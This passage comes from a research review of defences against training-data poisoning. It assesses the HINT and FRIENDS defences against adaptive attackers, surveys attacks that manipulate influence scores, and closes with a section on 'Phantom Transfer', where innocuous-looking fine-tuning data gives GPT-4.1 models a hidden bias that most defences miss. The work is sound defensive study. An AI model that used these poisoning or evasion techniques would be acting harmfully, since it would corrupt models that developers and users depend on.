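Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot succeed, because the success rates lie within a standard deviation of one another. The larger rise is 9.53 points, slightly more than either of the standard deviations they quote for it. Each quoted figure is in fact a standard error for 24 trials that either succeed or fail, since it equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)/24}$, where $p$ is the success rate.

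On that basis, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of planning for random noise runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 34, so the experiment can't show that adaptation fails. The quoted errors may also overstate the imprecision. Liu and colleagues tested 1,000 target images per dataset, so each dataset gave a percentage instead of a single success or failure, and percentages usually vary less. If they varied much less here, the nine-point rise could be real. The results for each dataset would settle this.

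FRIENDS still cut the adapted attacks' success by more than half, so it is useful even against an attacker who expects it. The attacker lost little by adapting, since the adapted poisons worked almost as well as the originals on undefended models. The paper reports no adapted version of Bullseye Polytope, which succeeded 35% of the time against FRIENDS even without adaptation.

### Why calculated noise is easier to predict

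HINT's noise is fully determined by the model, the training data and the trusted images. An attacker with similar data could therefore train a similar model, estimate the noise that the defender will add, and partly offset it in advance. No amount of computation would let the attacker predict freshly drawn random noise. HINT also leaves half of the images unchanged at its usual setting, so an attacker who could predict the selection would know which poisoned images would escape the noise.

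The more the noise varies between training runs, the harder it is to predict. Panda and colleagues found that influence functions picked out noticeably different images from run to run, which is bad for accuracy but helps keep the defence unpredictable. But Rosser and colleagues found that influence-guided changes computed on one network often had some effect on another. The variation could be measured by running HINT twice, with different random seeds and different trusted images, and comparing the two sets of noise.

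Offsetting the noise would also use up some of the attacker's budget. Van and colleagues gave both sides a budget of 0.062 in most of the targeted tests, so offsetting noise that reaches this limit would leave the attacker nothing for the attack itself. The defender could make the guided noise harder to predict by adding some random noise to it, though this would somewhat reduce accuracy.

### Can attackers manipulate influence scores?

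Several recent studies show that people can manipulate influence scores, though mostly to make money. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a developer pays the suppliers of the 100 training examples that most influence each validation example. A dishonest supplier makes small changes to its own data to get more of its examples into the top 100, without seeing the rest of the training set, the validation set or the model's weights.

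In the main image experiments, the supplier provided 100 of 11,000 training images and altered them after studying similar models trained on similar data. This raised its share of the paid places from 0.98% to 4.77% for a logistic regression on MNIST, which the developer scored with Koh and Liang's formula. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, scored with TRAK, its share rose from 0.95% to 2.13%. Random changes of the same size gave shares of 0.97% on MNIST and 1.25% on CIFAR-10, so most of the effect came from the direction of the changes. A simpler attack needed only the model's predictions. It made the images unusual for the model, since unusual examples tend to be influential, and gave the supplier 6.31% of the paid places on MNIST.

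These results suggest that keeping HINT's 1,000 images secret would give only limited protection, because the supplier succeeded with its own validation images. But the supplier raised scores, and most poisoners would want to lower them, since HINT adds noise to the images with the largest scores. An attacker could try to fill the selection with decoys. HINT selects 24,500 CIFAR-10 images at $r = 0.5$, so 490 decoys would fill only 2% of the selection, compared with 20% at $r = 0.05$.

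To hide a poison, an attacker has to give it a score near zero. Making its gradient small would achieve this, but a poison with a small gradient does little damage. A targeted poison may score near zero even with a large gradient. Its score is $-s\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell$, where $s$ depends on the trained model and the trusted images and is the same for every training image, so the score can be near zero if the gradient is nearly orthogonal to $s$. Such a poison can strongly affect the target while barely changing the average validation loss. None of these studies tested whether HINT would select it.

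*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) attacks a related measure, the memorization score, which estimates how much a model's performance on an example depends on having trained on it. The paper reports that someone who can only query the model can produce high-scoring images with modest computation, even when the developer uses state-of-the-art approximations of the score.

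*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) tests an attack that tampers with the model itself, which HINT's attacker can't do. On CIFAR-10 features, an attacker who controlled training moved a chosen example to the top of the influence ranking in 64% of attempts while lowering test accuracy by at most 3 points. Examples that already had extreme scores were easier to move, and a theorem shows that some datasets contain examples that no model in the family can move to the top. Two models with nearly the same accuracy can evidently rank the same data very differently, which is a reason for caution about any single ranking.

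### Attacks that nobody has tried on HINT

Van and colleagues planned work on backdoors in 2023, but it doesn't seem to have appeared, so HINT's performance against backdoor attacks is still unknown. HINT may struggle because clean trusted images don't contain the trigger and a backdoored model classifies them normally, so the validation loss gives it little information about the backdoor. Li and colleagues did trace backdoor poisons with influence scores, but they started from a test image that the attack had affected.

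HINT also leaves every label unchanged. A change of 0.062 per pixel is too small to make a cat look like a dog, so HINT can't repair a mislabelled image, although noise on other images might offset that image's effect.

Stealth is another untested dimension. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number, such as a house price. Their attacker chooses poisons to maximise

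$$\alpha\,L_{\text{val}} - (1-\alpha)\,R$$

where $L_{\text{val}}$ is the damage, here the model's error on clean validation data, and $R$ is the risk of detection. The risk is lowest for points about one standard deviation above or below the predictions of a clean model, where a poison looks like an ordinary noisy measurement. At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker cares only about damage, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ mostly about stealth.

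Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested three defences on four datasets, using linear regression and, on at least two of the datasets, neural networks. TRIM keeps the examples that the model fits best, Huber regression gives large errors less weight, and SEVER removes examples with unusual gradients. The attacker didn't know which defence was in use. With the stealthiest poisons, most of the defences made linear regression less accurate than it was with no defence, because they tended to discard or discount genuine data. Stealthier poisons do less damage to an undefended model, so the attacker needs more of them.

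Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that uses the model's uncertainty to decide which points to reject. They report that it outperforms earlier defences when there are many stealthy poisons.

The study raises concerns mainly about methods that look for outliers, such as EPIC. HINT doesn't assume that poisons look unusual, and none of the three tested defences uses a trusted set to guide training. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe one that does, DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items), but did not include it in these tests. DUTI is similar in approach to HINT and looks for the training examples with the most influence on the error over a small trusted set.

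### How far this carries over to language models

HINT was designed for images, where a pixel can be made slightly darker, but words can't be changed by small amounts in the same way. A language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers. A defender could add noise to those numbers during training, though the result would no longer correspond to any readable text. HINT's selection step is easier to apply to text, as Thota and Nilizadeh showed when they ranked training examples for summarisation models by influence.

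Poison in text can also be very hard to locate. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on data that looked like short, ordinary answers to ordinary requests. The models acquired a hidden bias towards a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. None of eleven data-level defences consistently stopped the attack, although one of these was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Word-frequency checks and a language-model judge flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the defender knew the target and how the attack worked.

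In the most drastic defence, another model paraphrased every answer. The table shows the percentage of times the fine-tuned models named the target when asked for a favourite in the target's category. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | GPT-4.1, control | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini, control | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 44 | 66 | 32 |
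| Reagan | 80 | 60 | 78 | 24 |
| Stalin | 33 | 8 | 59 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 44 | 36 | 52 |

Paraphrasing lowered the rate from 58% to 36% on average, and for Reagan on the smaller model it removed more than two thirds of the effect. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing. Even so, most of the attacks still worked. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini, but not the other three.

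Draganov and colleagues' main datasets were entirely poisoned, so their setup resembles the $\rho = 1.0$ experiments on images more than a targeted attack with a few bad examples. When they diluted the poison with clean data, the attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. They did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern.

None of the eleven defences used influence scores. A trusted set of ordinary requests would probably not help, because the poisoned answers are good ones and the fondness for the target hardly affects the loss on unrelated questions. A trusted set with questions about the target might reveal which examples matter, but the defender would first have to suspect the target. Questioning the trained model may be more practical. When Draganov and colleagues asked the pro-Reagan models directly about their preferences,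 a judge model flagged something odd in every evaluation, compared with 30% for a clean model. The same questions were much less effective when the fondness appeared only in response to a trigger.
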